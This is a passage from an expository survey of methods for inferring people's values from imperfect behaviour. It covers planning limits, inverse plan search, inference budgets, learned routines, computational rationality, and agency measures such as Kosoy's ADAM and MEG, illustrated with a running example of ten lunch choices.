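and ignores everything after that. Evans and colleagues used such a limit in *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015), where, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, the agent assigns zero reward to states beyond a horizon. An impatient person considers the later rewards but gives them less weight. With hyperbolic discounting they compare options by

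r₀ + r₁/(1 + k) + r₂/(1 + 2k) + …

Suppose the person with the ten lunches is at the shop. As before, a doughnut is worth 6 now and a salad is worth 10 one step later. On some days they have an important afternoon meeting, which raises the salad's value to 20.

| Person | Doughnut | Salad, ordinary day | Salad, meeting day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead (C = 1) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Impatient (k = 1) | 6 | 5 | 10 |

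Both people buy the doughnut on an ordinary day. On a meeting day, the impatient person has the salad, but the short-sighted person still buys the doughnut, because rewards beyond their planning limit cannot affect their choice, however large those rewards are.

Impatience and a fixed look-ahead limit also make people change their minds in opposite directions. An impatient person sets out for the salad but buys a doughnut at the shop. Someone with C = 2 heads for the doughnut because, one step before the shop, the salad's benefit is still beyond their look-ahead. At the shop they can foresee both outcomes, and they choose the salad. A fixed look-ahead limit therefore has trouble explaining Alice, who set out for the vegetarian cafe and gave in to doughnuts on the way.

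Someone who looks only at the present step makes the same choice in every situation as someone who gives every later reward a weight of zero. Researchers call both "myopic". *Agent Design Space* (artint.info) uses the term for an agent that looks one step ahead, while *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) uses "perfectly myopic" for caring only about immediate rewards. The difference matters to an assistant because telling someone who doesn't look ahead how they will feel later could change their choice, while an impatient person has already taken that into account.

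The textbook's method adds the look-ahead limit, C, to the unknowns that Evans and colleagues' learner already inferred from Alice's and Beth's paths. If the learner knew that the lunches were worth 6 and 10, one doughnut purchase at β = 1 would favor C = 1 over C = 2 by about 55 to one. If it didn't know the values, C = 2 with the doughnut valued at 10 and the salad at 6 would explain the purchase almost equally well.

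Some evidence suggests that people plan this way. *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* reports an experiment in which people chose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The model that best matched their choices combined forgetful learning with a partly short-sighted rule, which picks each option as though only one more chance to learn remained. Of the simple strategies compared, this rule also came closest to the performance of an ideal learner.

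### Plans that fail

A strict look-ahead limit cannot explain how people reach distant goals. If the only reward is a gem 20 steps away, someone who considers only rewards within five steps would wander until they happened to come that close to it. People usually have at least a rough idea of which way to go.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore give the simulated person an estimate of how far each position is from the goal. In a maze, this might be the distance ignoring walls. The person then alternates between thinking and acting:

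1. They draw a search budget at random, which is the number of positions they will consider before they stop.
2. They search outward from where they are, and usually extend the most promising route first.
3. When the budget runs out, they follow the partial plan they have.
4. When the plan ends, or something unexpected happens, they search again.

For each position s, let f(s) be the cost of getting there plus the estimated cost of the rest of the trip. The person considers s next with probability

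P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s)/τ)

where τ sets how erratic the search is. This has the same form as the Boltzmann model, but the randomness is in the thinking. Once the person has a plan, they carry it out reliably, so a few steps can reveal a lot about what they intend.

In one of the test mazes, colored gems lie behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that wants the blue gem uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, when it should have collected two more keys first, so it can no longer get the gem. Opening that door makes sense for an agent that wants the blue gem and looks only a short way ahead, but not for one that has planned the whole route. The learner inferred the right goal as soon as the agent opened the door. Methods that assume every goal is achievable cannot infer the right goal after an irreversible mistake.

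The inference algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps many guesses about the goal and the current plan, like the particle filter that Zhu and colleagues used for forgetting. After each observed step, it extends only the guesses whose plans have run out, gives more weight to those that predicted the step, and replaces the poor ones. It sometimes brings back a discarded goal or revises a plan from the point where the plan diverged from the observed path.

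Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with a Boltzmann learner. They also tested a Boltzmann learner that had the observed paths in advance, which helped it to focus its computation but would be impossible in live use. These are the percentages of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the path:

| Task | Possible goals | Plan search | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with paths in advance |
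|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67 | 92 | 86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74 | 33 | 80 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91 | 56 | 96 |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87 | 5 | 100 |

The ordinary Boltzmann learner did no better than chance on the gem and server tasks, mainly because its computation didn't finish. The table is therefore stronger evidence that plan search is fast than that it models mistakes more accurately. On the gem task, plan search averaged 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 for the Boltzmann learner.

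A comparison with human judgments gives more direct evidence about mistakes. Eight people watched an agent follow ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged its goal as each path unfolded. Their judgments correlated at 0.89 with those of plan search and at 0.51 with those of the better-informed Boltzmann learner. On one path, the agent turned back to fetch a key it had passed. The Boltzmann learner kept favoring the wrong gem because its noise model treats undoing an earlier step as a fairly likely slip. As with the judgments of Alice and Beth, a match with human observers shows only that the model shares their assumptions.

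The learner also inferred goals from the moves of five real people, and ranked the true goal first 79 percent of the time for gems and 73 percent for blocks. So the method can still work when someone plans differently from the way it assumes. In every test, though, the researchers wrote a short list of candidate goals that included the true one, and wanting to use up keys was never on the list.

### Inferring how long someone thought

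Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set the distribution of search budgets themselves. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer both the distribution and the rewards from behavior.

Their main objection to the Boltzmann model is that its probabilities depend only on how good each action is, not on how hard that is to work out. In their example, an agent in a maze can go to an orange star or a blue star. It goes to the orange star when both are easy to reach. In a second maze, the route to the orange star is equally short but harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. The Boltzmann model predicts the same behavior in both mazes because the values are the same.

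Suppose a person can eat at a café on the square or at a noodle shop that is equally far away but down some confusing alleys. At first, a learner thinks the person is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to find or not find the route through the alleys. Ignoring noise, the person eats at the café if they prefer it, or if they prefer noodles but can't find the way. Seeing them eat at the café once therefore lowers the learner's probability that they prefer noodles from a half to a third. If the noodle shop then opens a stall on the square and the person eats there, the learner can conclude that they preferred noodles all along and hadn't found the route. Observing choices that require different amounts of planning can thus help the learner separate a person's preferences from their planning limits.

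Let b be the budget, which Jacob and colleagues define as the number of steps for which the person runs a planning algorithm before acting. The learner doesn't see b, so it averages over the possibilities:

P(a | s) = Σ_b P(b) P(a | s, R, b)

The learner then adjusts the reward R and the budget probabilities P(b) to make the observed actions as probable as possible. Rerunning the planner for every budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use *anytime algorithms*, which have a usable answer whenever they stop. One run of 20 steps also produces the answers for all the shorter budgets.

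Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on five simulated agents in mazes with five exits, with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The learner recovered the budgets almost perfectly, whereas a Boltzmann learner's estimates of β did not differ significantly between the agents. The budget model predicted 44 percent of the agents' next moves, against 20 percent for the Boltzmann model. They suggest that the budget model's remaining errors came from mistaken estimates of the rewards. This is discouraging for value inference, because the learner had identified the limit and still got the values partly wrong. However, some of the prediction errors were unavoidable because the simulated agents chose partly at random.

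They then applied the method to 948 games in which one person described a color so that another could pick it out of three. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player would understand a word. The weakest players' descriptions fitted a model with no such reasoning, and better players' fitted a mixture. In chess, the budget was the number of positions considered. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move.

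These patterns suggest that the budgets measure something real, but inferring the budgets did little to improve prediction. In chess, the method predicted 44.2 percent of moves, compared with 43.6 percent for a model that gave everyone the same budget. In the color game, it matched the noise model when Jacob and colleagues grouped players by skill, and did slightly worse when they grouped games by difficulty. Both applications to people took the goal as known, since chess players want to win and the speakers wanted their partners to pick the right color. Only the simulated mazes tested whether the learner could recover unknown values.

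### Familiar routines

People also save effort by reusing routines they already know. Cundy and Filan model such a person as choosing among these routines, which they call options. Their traveler, for example, decides between walking and taking a taxi. Each option has a set of situations where it can start, a rule for what to do and a condition for stopping. A single step counts as a very short option, and the person chooses among all the options by the Boltzmann formula.

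An observer sees the steps but not the routines behind them, so the learner has to

1. list every way of dividing the path into routines and single steps;
2. calculate how likely the person was to choose each sequence, for a given reward function;
3. add up these probabilities and apply Bayes' rule.

A person can take the first two steps of a three-step path one at a time or as a single routine. If they choose the routine with probability 0.6 and each of four directions with probability 0.1, the path has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1³, or 0.061. Without the routine and with all four directions equally likely, the probability would be 0.25³, or about 0.016. A learner whose model omits the routine may account for the higher probability by inferring that the person enjoys the places along the way.

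Cundy and Filan simulated a taxi driver who sometimes followed a routine of going to a familiar spot first and finishing the trip from there. The learner had to work out which squares of a small grid the driver could enter without penalty, choosing among about 6.7 million possible reward functions. When its model included the routines, it became confident of the true reward function and remained so, but when its model left them out, each additional trip made it more certain that the true reward function was wrong. In another test, the learner didn't know the routines but considered sets of up to three, each leading to one of 16 plausible squares. After five trips, it gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the learner without routines.

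The improvement on human data was smaller. In the online game Wikispeedia, players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Cundy and Filan tested how well their learner could distinguish a player's target from a random article at the same distance. Adding routines for reaching well-connected pages, such as "United States" or "Europe", raised its accuracy from 62 to 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best fit used about 150 routines. Cundy and Filan left out games in which players clicked the back button, and those games probably included many of the clearest mistakes. The method also becomes impractical for long paths and large sets of routines, because the number of ways to divide a path grows exponentially.

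### The best a limited person can do

In all these models, a researcher chooses a way of planning and then restricts it. *Computational rationality* also assumes that people make the best use of what they have. The researcher specifies the person's goal, experience and cognitive limits, then computes the best strategy under those limits. Mistakes follow from this calculation, so the researcher doesn't have to specify each one. Ortega and Braun's derivation of the Boltzmann formula from the cost of information is a simple case, and Zhu and colleagues' forgetful maze-walkers are a recent one. The announcement of a 2015 workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, lists reevaluating the evidence for human irrationality among the uses of this approach.

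Researchers can test this assumption if they measure the limits separately. *Boundedly Optimal Short-Term Remembering* (2015) reports two experiments on whether people keep information in their heads or rely on an external record. In one phase, participants had no choice of strategy, and the researchers measured how well each person performed. The researchers then used these measurements to predict what each participant would do when free to choose, without fitting the theory to those choices.

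Computational rationality can also explain why the other items on a menu change people's preferences. Suppose a café sells fresh doughnuts and salads, and then adds stale doughnuts. Nobody wants a stale doughnut, but adding them can make people more likely to choose a fresh doughnut over a salad. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. It violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the Boltzmann model assumes. Bobu and colleagues' correction for similar options would make the model's predictions worse here, because it lowers a doughnut's weight when another doughnut is added.

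The effect can be sensible for someone who is unsure what they will enjoy. Suppose each item's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so each has an expected value of 1/2. The person finds it difficult to compare a doughnut with a salad, but can easily see that the fresh doughnut is better than the stale one. Knowing that it is the better of two raises its expected value to 2/3, while the salad stays at 1/2. The person now has a reason to choose the fresh doughnut, although their tastes haven't changed. A Boltzmann learner that saw only this menu would infer that they value doughnuts more than salad.

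*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (2024) builds a learner on a model of this kind, in which people receive noisy impressions of each option's value and how the options compare, and then choose as well as they can. Inferring values from choices with the original model takes too much computation, so the researchers replaced it with a fast approximation, the computationally rational choice surrogate (CRCS). On large sets of human choices, CRCS gave significantly better inferences than variants of the Bradley–Terry model, which is the two-option Boltzmann formula. This was true both when the learner used existing data and when it chose which questions to ask. The evidence that CRCS leads to better outcomes for the person comes from simulations.

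The original cognitive model did not fit some of the human data, so the researchers added an extension that learns how one feature of the options affects the weight people give to another. For instance, high prices might make diners care more about health. The extension describes such effects without deriving them from a cognitive limit, which loses part of the approach's appeal. A learner can fit the effect of prices on a diner's choices and still not know whether to count it as a mistake.

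*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends inverse planning to limits on attention. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) is about choosing environments where a person's behavior reveals the most about how they think. The meeting-day lunch is a small example of such an environment.

### Real goals and specific limits

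Like the agency treatment, these models allow for someone who has a goal but is only moderately good at pursuing it. The agent that wasted its key, for example, still wanted the blue gem. Because the attempt counts as evidence, a learner can infer a goal that the person never reaches.

The agency treatment scores how well a policy serves a goal without having to explain why the policy falls short. For the models in this section, a researcher has to supply that explanation by specifying the planning algorithm, the kinds of routine a person might have, or the noise in their comparisons. A look-ahead limit of one step would account for the two doughnuts even if the person values salad more, and so would a routine of buying the first food on the way.

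If the researcher can choose any limit, computational rationality can justify any behavior, because whatever a person does is the best option for someone who cannot do anything else. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's perfect optimizer, except that the researcher tailors the limit, rather than the reward, to the policy. The memory experiments avoided the problem by measuring each person's abilities before predicting their choices. For the ten lunches, a researcher could measure how far ahead the person looks in a route-planning game with known rewards, much as Ghosal and colleagues fit β. The researcher would then have to assume that the person looks equally far ahead when hungry.

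## Measuring how strongly a policy pursues a goal

In the agency approach, the learner takes a policy as it is and calculates how hard it would be to serve a particular goal as well as that policy does.

If someone reaches the central station by nine every morning, from a different part of town each day and despite strikes and road closures, that is good evidence that they want to get there, because hardly any short set of instructions would achieve it. A stone that rolls down a hill also reaches the bottom every time, but "move downhill" is a very short instruction, so the stone's success is no evidence that it wants anything. One could instead say that the stone's goal was to follow exactly the path it took. Few other paths would meet that goal, but the goal takes as long to describe as the path itself.

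In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy combines these two considerations in a score g, called the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM).

### Competence minus complexity

To score a policy π on a utility function U, a learner would

1. calculate the expected utility of following π;
2. find every policy that does at least as well;
3. take the simplest of these and measure its description complexity in bits;
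4. subtract the description complexity of U.

Suppose the simplest policy that does as well as π takes 5,000 bits to describe. The score is 4,800 if U takes 200 bits, but only 100 if U is so detailed that it takes 4,900 bits.

Expected utility depends on beliefs about the world, so the score needs a prior over possible worlds. Kosoy uses Solomonoff priors, which cover every world that a program could simulate and halve a world's weight for each extra bit in its program. A program's length depends on the programming language, so choosing a language M also means choosing beliefs. For example, if M has a one-symbol command for "the salad bar closes early on shop days", worlds where this is true get more weight.

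The score g is the best result over all utility functions and all such languages:

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

where the minimum covers every policy π′ with E_M[U | π′] ≥ E_M[U | π]

- π is the policy to score, and π′ is any policy that does at least as well.
- U is a utility function that a computer could calculate, with values from 0 to 1.
- M is a universal programming language, meaning one that can express any program. It stands for the person's initial beliefs.
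- E_M[U | π] is the average utility of following π, according to those beliefs.
- K(π′) is the description complexity of π′.
- K(U, M) is the description complexity of U and M together.

Strictly speaking, "max" is a supremum, a value that the scores may approach without reaching.

Kosoy lists four properties of g. The first is that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, has an infinite score. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected utility under a Solomonoff prior, and no computer could run it. If its goal is demanding enough, no program of finite length can do as well as AIXI.

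Second, the score of a policy π that a computer can run is at most about K(π), because π is itself one of the policies that do at least as well as π, so the simplest of them cannot be more complex than π. Kosoy therefore suggests reading g as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

The third property is that scores have no upper limit among computable policies. For every number n, some computable policy scores at least about n, and nearly all the bits in its description contribute to that score. The proof uses a utility function for which no computable policy is perfect. Only finitely many policies have descriptions shorter than n bits, so some computable policy beats the best of them. The simplest policy that does so has a description of at least n bits. Nothing simpler does as well, so its score is its complexity minus the complexity of the goal.

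Finally, changing the language used to measure complexity changes g by at most a constant. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's c, the constant could be large. It would hardly matter for a policy that scores a million bits, but it could change the result for one that scores five bits.

A complicated policy can have a low score. A long random table of actions, for example, has a long description but is unlikely to serve any simple goal well. Kosoy conjectures that if a program generates policies at random, their average score is at most about the complexity of the program. She also leaves open whether any machine with n internal states scores close to the upper bound for such machines, which is on the order of n log n.

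Short programs can pursue goals very well, which is a problem for the measure. The program "simulate every plan for an astronomically long time and follow the best one" takes few bits to write, even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to run. A policy could therefore pursue its goal very skillfully and still have a low score. Kosoy expects to replace K with a measure that accounts for computing time.

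### Reading off the utility function

To infer values, Kosoy starts with a simpler version, g₀, in which the prior ζ is fixed in advance:

g₀(π) = max over U of [ min K(π′) − K(U) ]

where the minimum covers every policy π′ with E_ζ[U | π′] ≥ E_ζ[U | π]

The candidates for the person's utility function are the functions that reach the maximum or come close to it. There may be several, and the definition gives no way to choose among them.

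The contrived utility function U_con, which rewards exactly what the person does, is not normally among them. Since π gets the highest possible utility under U_con, only policies that behave like π do as well, and the first term is at most K(π). But a description of U_con has to contain π, so K(U_con) is also about K(π), and the difference is about zero or less. A goal will score higher if it is much shorter to describe but still hard to pursue as well as the person does.

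Kosoy's score avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Their theorem concerns the combined complexity of a reward function and an error model. Kosoy's score includes no error model. It falls with the complexity of the goal and rises with the complexity of the simplest policy that achieves the goal at least as well as the person's policy does. If the person is assumed to value nothing, or to minimize their reward perfectly, every policy does at least as well as theirs, so this second term is close to zero. The term is also small for negated goals, because a policy that serves health well usually serves ill health badly and is therefore easy to match.

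This does not contradict the theorem, because the score adds the assumption that people want what they are good at getting.

The choice of language could still affect which utility function is assigned to a policy. Kosoy sees no canonical way to assign one to a rock, and expects that changing the language would change the assigned function for most policies. She expects the assignment to be more stable for a policy with a very high g₀, provided the prior ζ stays the same. If the prior changes with the language, g₀ itself is no longer stable.

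She also proposed a precise conjecture for the extreme case of an ideal agent, one that does exactly what AIXI would do for some computable utility function. The conjecture was that if the same policy is ideal for two computable utility functions, the two must be *locally equivalent*. This means that among histories that share a long enough beginning, one function equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. That difference would not affect any choice among those histories.

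*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* includes a correction noting that the conjecture was false as stated. Suppose an ideal agent never orders soup on the first day. If its utility function is changed so that every history beginning with soup has utility 0, the lowest possible value, the agent's policy remains ideal because it never orders the soup. But the original utility function may have ranked some of those histories far above others, while the new one gives them all the same utility. This difference could matter for an assistant that puts people in situations they would never have chosen.

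Two utility functions can differ even along the path the agent does take. Let n be the number of salads someone eats before their first other lunch, and consider the utility functions 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and 1 − 3⁻ⁿ. Eating salad forever is the best policy for both. But suppose the person had to choose between exactly two salads and a coin flip between one salad and salads forever. Under the first function, both options have an expected utility of 0.75. Under the second, the two certain salads are better, by 0.89 to 0.83. Someone who always succeeds in eating salad never faces this choice, so their policy cannot show which utility function they have. This person's policy is simple and would have a very low score, so the example does not rule out a version of the conjecture for policies with infinite g₀. Kosoy writes that other versions may be true.

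Her argument also assumed that the policy is ideal for some computable utility function. An infinite g₀ does not seem to guarantee this, although she suggests that a nearly computable utility function might always exist.

### Where beliefs come in

Because g₀ uses a fixed prior, it cannot explain a mistake as a false belief. If someone buys doughnuts because they wrongly think the salad bar closes early on shop days, g₀ can only treat the doughnuts as part of the goal or as a failure to pursue it. With g, the learner can combine the goal of eating healthily with a language M in which worlds where the salad bar closes early are simple. The person may then be pursuing that goal well given their beliefs. This explanation is penalised for the complexity of M as well as U, so the learner prefers it only if the belief is simple to describe and makes the person look much more competent.

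Only some errors fit this pattern. The beliefs in g follow Bayes' rule, so a person who sees the open salad bar every day would normally come to believe that it is open. To explain why someone still believes it is closed, a learner has to assume a stronger and stronger prior as the evidence builds up. Bad reasoning from evidence can appear in g only as a general lack of skill.

Searching over both beliefs and goals also brings back the ambiguity of the walk to the noodle shop, since the person may have been confident that it was open or may have loved noodles very much. Kosoy notes that some changes to the utility function and the prior cancel each other out. She therefore suggests that a learner try to recover the product of the utility function and the prior, which determines the choices. But to correct a false belief, an assistant would need to know the belief separately.

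### The ten lunches in bits

Kosoy also gives a version of the score based on probability, g′:

g′(π) = max over U and M of [ log₂(1 / Pr(E_M[U | π′] ≥ E_M[U | π])) − K(U, M) ]

Here π′ is a policy drawn at random from a Solomonoff prior, which gives simpler policies more weight, and Pr is the probability that π′ does at least as well as π. Each time that probability halves, the goal's score rises by one bit.

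The score g′ is at most about g. If the simplest policy that does as well has a description of K bits, the prior gives it a weight of at least about 2⁻ᴷ, so a policy drawn from the prior has at least about that chance of doing as well. Kosoy does not know whether the two scores always agree to within a constant. She slightly prefers g because she can show that, for some policies with arbitrarily high scores, g is close to the policy's full complexity, but she has no such result for g′.

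A toy calculation with g′ shows how the score separates slips from values. It uses a uniform prior over policies instead of the Solomonoff prior and leaves out beliefs. An agent chooses between two lunches on each of ten days, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. We treat these as equally likely policies.

Suppose first that the person values salad, so utility is the number of salads eaten. They ate eight. Of the 1,024 possible policies, one gives ten salads, ten give nine and 45 give eight, so 56 do at least as well as theirs. The score for this goal is log₂(1,024/56), or 4.19 bits.

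Now suppose they value salad except near the shop, where they value a doughnut. Only the person's own policy satisfies this goal perfectly, so the goal scores log₂(1,024), or 10 bits. We then subtract the number of bits needed to describe the exception. If that is less than 5.81, adding the exception improves the score, and the learner counts the doughnuts as something the person values. If it is more, the learner still treats them as errors.

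Finally, suppose the same two doughnuts had fallen on days with nothing in common. One could describe them as exceptions by stating how many of the ten days are exceptions (11 possibilities) and then which two days they are (45 possibilities). This takes log₂(11 × 45), or about 9 bits, so the learner would treat these doughnuts as errors.

| Goal | Policies that do at least as well | Bits earned | Extra cost | Score |
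|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values salad | 56 | 4.19 | 0 | 4.19 |
| Values salad, except near the shop | 1 | 10 | c | 10 − c |
| Values salad, except on two unrelated days | 1 | 10 | 8.95 | 1.05 |
| Values doughnuts | 1,013 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |

The scores leave out the cost of naming a food, which is the same in every row.

Whether the shop exception wins depends on the language used to describe it. If "near the shop" is one of 16 circumstances that are equally easy to describe, it takes 4 bits to specify, and the exception wins with a score of 6 against 4.19. If it is one of 200, it takes 7.64 bits, and the exception loses. The result for the unrelated days is not very secure either. If the learner already knew that there were exactly two exceptions, describing those days would take only 5.49 bits, and that explanation would narrowly win.

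A longer record makes the contrast clearer. Suppose the person eats a doughnut on all 73 shop days in a year and salad on the other 292 days. "Values salad" then scores about 105 bits, while the version with the shop exception scores 365 before subtracting the bits needed to describe the exception. The exception therefore improves the score if describing it takes fewer than about 260 bits, which "near the shop" surely does. If the 73 doughnuts fell on unrelated days, listing them would take about 268 bits, more than the 260 gained, so they would remain errors. With this way of listing exceptions, the same is true whenever unrelated doughnuts are in the minority. The toy score therefore handles random slips well, but like the Boltzmann model, it treats a repeated lapse at the shop as evidence of what the person values.

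The uniform prior exaggerates this effect, because it credits a simple rule with another bit each time the person follows it. Over a lifetime, it would also give a high score to a rule that only restates the person's policy. Suppose a person makes two trillion yes-or-no choices, and a complete description of their policy takes one trillion bits. Under a uniform prior, "do exactly this" gets two trillion bits of credit minus one trillion for its description, for a score of one trillion. Under a Solomonoff prior, it gets only about one trillion bits of credit, so its score is about zero.

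But if we apply g₀ itself to the ten lunches, every goal scores about zero. "Always order salad" is a very short program, and following it would produce more salads than the person ordered. The person's own rule, salad except near the shop, is not much longer, and the goal it serves perfectly takes about as many bits to describe as the rule does. Ordering lunch takes too little skill to reveal a goal by this standard. A record of the person finding salad in unfamiliar cities would reveal more about their goal.

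### A perfect agent with one flaw

The toy calculation suggests that a simple, constant error is more likely to look like a value when the person's behavior is otherwise highly skilled. The effect becomes extreme at the limit. The argument below is a deduction from the definition of g₀, not one of Kosoy's results.

An agent might pursue a demanding goal U perfectly, except that it always buys a doughnut when it passes the shop. The doughnuts leave its expected utility a small amount δ below the best possible. No computable policy reaches that maximum, but some come within δ of it, and the simplest of these has a finite length. The score for U is therefore finite.

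If U is changed slightly so that a doughnut is the right choice at the shop, the agent may be exactly optimal for the altered utility function. In that case, no program of finite length does as well, and the altered function has an infinite score. Even after accounting for the few bits needed to describe the exception, the altered function scores infinitely higher than U, however small the agent's error and however high U's score.

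This requires an alteration that changes the best choice at the shop and nowhere else. An ideal agent that simply enjoyed doughnuts would also go out of its way to pass the shop, and this agent doesn't. If every alteration would also change the best choice elsewhere, the agent is not exactly optimal for any of them, and its doughnut choices may still count as errors.

The difficulty would remain even if we allowed for different beliefs. Under g, there might be a language M for which an agent with the original goal would buy the doughnut because of a false belief. That explanation could also have an infinite score, and then we could not use g to tell whether the agent liked doughnuts or was misinformed. Scores for real people would be finite, so the complexity of describing an exception would still affect them.

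### Agents and devices

Two measures of how far a policy pursues a goal, proposed by other researchers, treat errors differently from Kosoy's. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a *device*. They describe an agent by the function it optimizes, and a device directly by how it responds to its inputs. Their approach builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we treat something as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict it.

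A thermostat is a borderline case because its mechanism, "start heating when the temperature is too low", is about as simple to describe as its goal, "keep the temperature close to the setting". The neural network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo has a goal that is much simpler to describe than its mechanism, since the goal is just to win and the mechanism is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

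If devices and agents are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

The agent side of the calculation averages over possible goals and over every noise level ε from 0 to 1. At each step, the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise chooses at random among the rest, so a disastrous mistake is as likely as a trivial one.

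Orseau and colleagues tested this by moving a triangle around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of each path, so a lower number means a better explanation. A difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
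| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon by a long detour | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

On the detour, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. The agent explanation was still favored by nearly 100,000 to one, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. For the path that changed direction, Orseau and colleagues used a model that allows the goal to change occasionally. When they assumed a single goal instead, the path looked more like a device's.

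Applying their formulas to the ten lunches gives a result much like the one for the thermostat. A device with separate responses to shop days and other days would produce these lunches with probability 1/27. An agent that aims for either salad or doughnuts would produce them with probability 1/495, so the chance that the person is an agent is 5 percent. This chance depends heavily on which goals we consider possible, and rises to 46 percent if we add "salad, except near the shop" as a third.

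These formulas also cannot distinguish a person who values salad and errs 20 percent of the time from one who values doughnuts and errs 80 percent of the time. The two goals fit equally well when there are only two lunches to choose from and every ε is equally likely beforehand. To tell them apart, a learner would have to assume that people err less than half the time.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

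MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the Boltzmann model to define a graded measure. Their maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the amount by which a goal improves predictions of a policy's actions, compared with guessing at random. For a single decision with N options,

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ log P_β(a | s) − log(1/N) ]

Here P_β(a | s) is the Boltzmann probability of action a in situation s, given the utility function U. For a series of decisions, the measure sums the terms, and the Boltzmann probabilities account for randomness in the agent's own later choices. The measure fits β to the policy, so an imperfect agent can still score above zero. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting β halves.

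In one of their examples, a mouse can go left or right to find cheese. If it always goes toward the cheese, its score is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. If it does so 80 percent of the time, its score is 0.19. The person with the ten lunches chose salad 80 percent of the time, so their score for valuing salad is also 0.19 per lunch. If the utility function can depend on the route as well as the food, then "salad, except near the shop" predicts every lunch, and the score rises to 0.69.

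MEG has no penalty for complicated goals, so the version with the exception would always score higher. MacDermott and colleagues prevent contrived goals by restricting what the utility function can depend on. The doughnuts count as errors if utility can depend only on the food, but as part of the goal if it can depend on the route. If utility can depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible MEG score. Kosoy's measure instead penalizes the exception, with the penalty measured in bits.

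Like the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, MEG does not distinguish a goal from its opposite without an added rule. The best β can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for wanting it. MacDermott and colleagues mention making the score negative for policies that do worse than chance. Kosoy's g doesn't need this correction, because it counts only policies that do at least as well as the one being measured.

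Their experiments also show how a learner can infer a goal that is too narrow. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, they enlarged the target area from one square to several and computed the best policy for each version. As the task became easier, the score for the true goal fell. The score stayed high when a program searched for the best-fitting goal, because the policy always went to the nearest target squares and so its behavior looked aimed at only those squares. Someone who would be happy with any salad bar but always visits the nearest one might likewise seem to care about that one in particular.

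MEG can also be high for something a policy pursues only as a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects an outcome only through an intermediate step, the policy is at least as goal-directed toward the step as toward the outcome. If the person's choice of lunch affects their health only through the food they eat, their score for wanting the food will be at least as high as their score for wanting health.

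Computing the measure requires being able to try different policies in the person's environment, so records of past behavior are not enough. The score also depends on where the behavior takes place, so two nearly identical policies can have very different scores if a different first step leads them to different places.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises conceptual and technical objections to MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Orseau and colleagues accept this from the start, since the probability they calculate depends on the observer's prior knowledge. Kosoy's measure depends less on the observer, because a change of language shifts g by at most a constant. But to identify a person's goal, an observer still needs that constant to be small compared with the person's score.

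## Treating a human as an agent of limited agency

Kosoy's measure gives a best-scoring goal for any policy. Treating that goal as what a person values requires the further assumption that people have goals and that their lapses are failures to reach them.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy defends this claim against the objection that behavioral economics has shown people to have no utility function. She argues that if people act differently once they recognize an irrationality, the irrational act indicates some obstacle and does not reflect their preferences. The obstacle may be limited resources, a vanishing error or noise.

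### Limits, vanishing errors and noise

Limited resources are the best-supported explanation of human biases. Srivastava's dissertation reports simulations in which agents that try to spend as little mental effort as possible show many of the biases that economists have found in people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) collects similar explanations of single biases. For example, someone with time to consider only a few possible outcomes may sensibly give extra attention to the extreme ones. These results show that limited resources could produce the biases, but not that they do.

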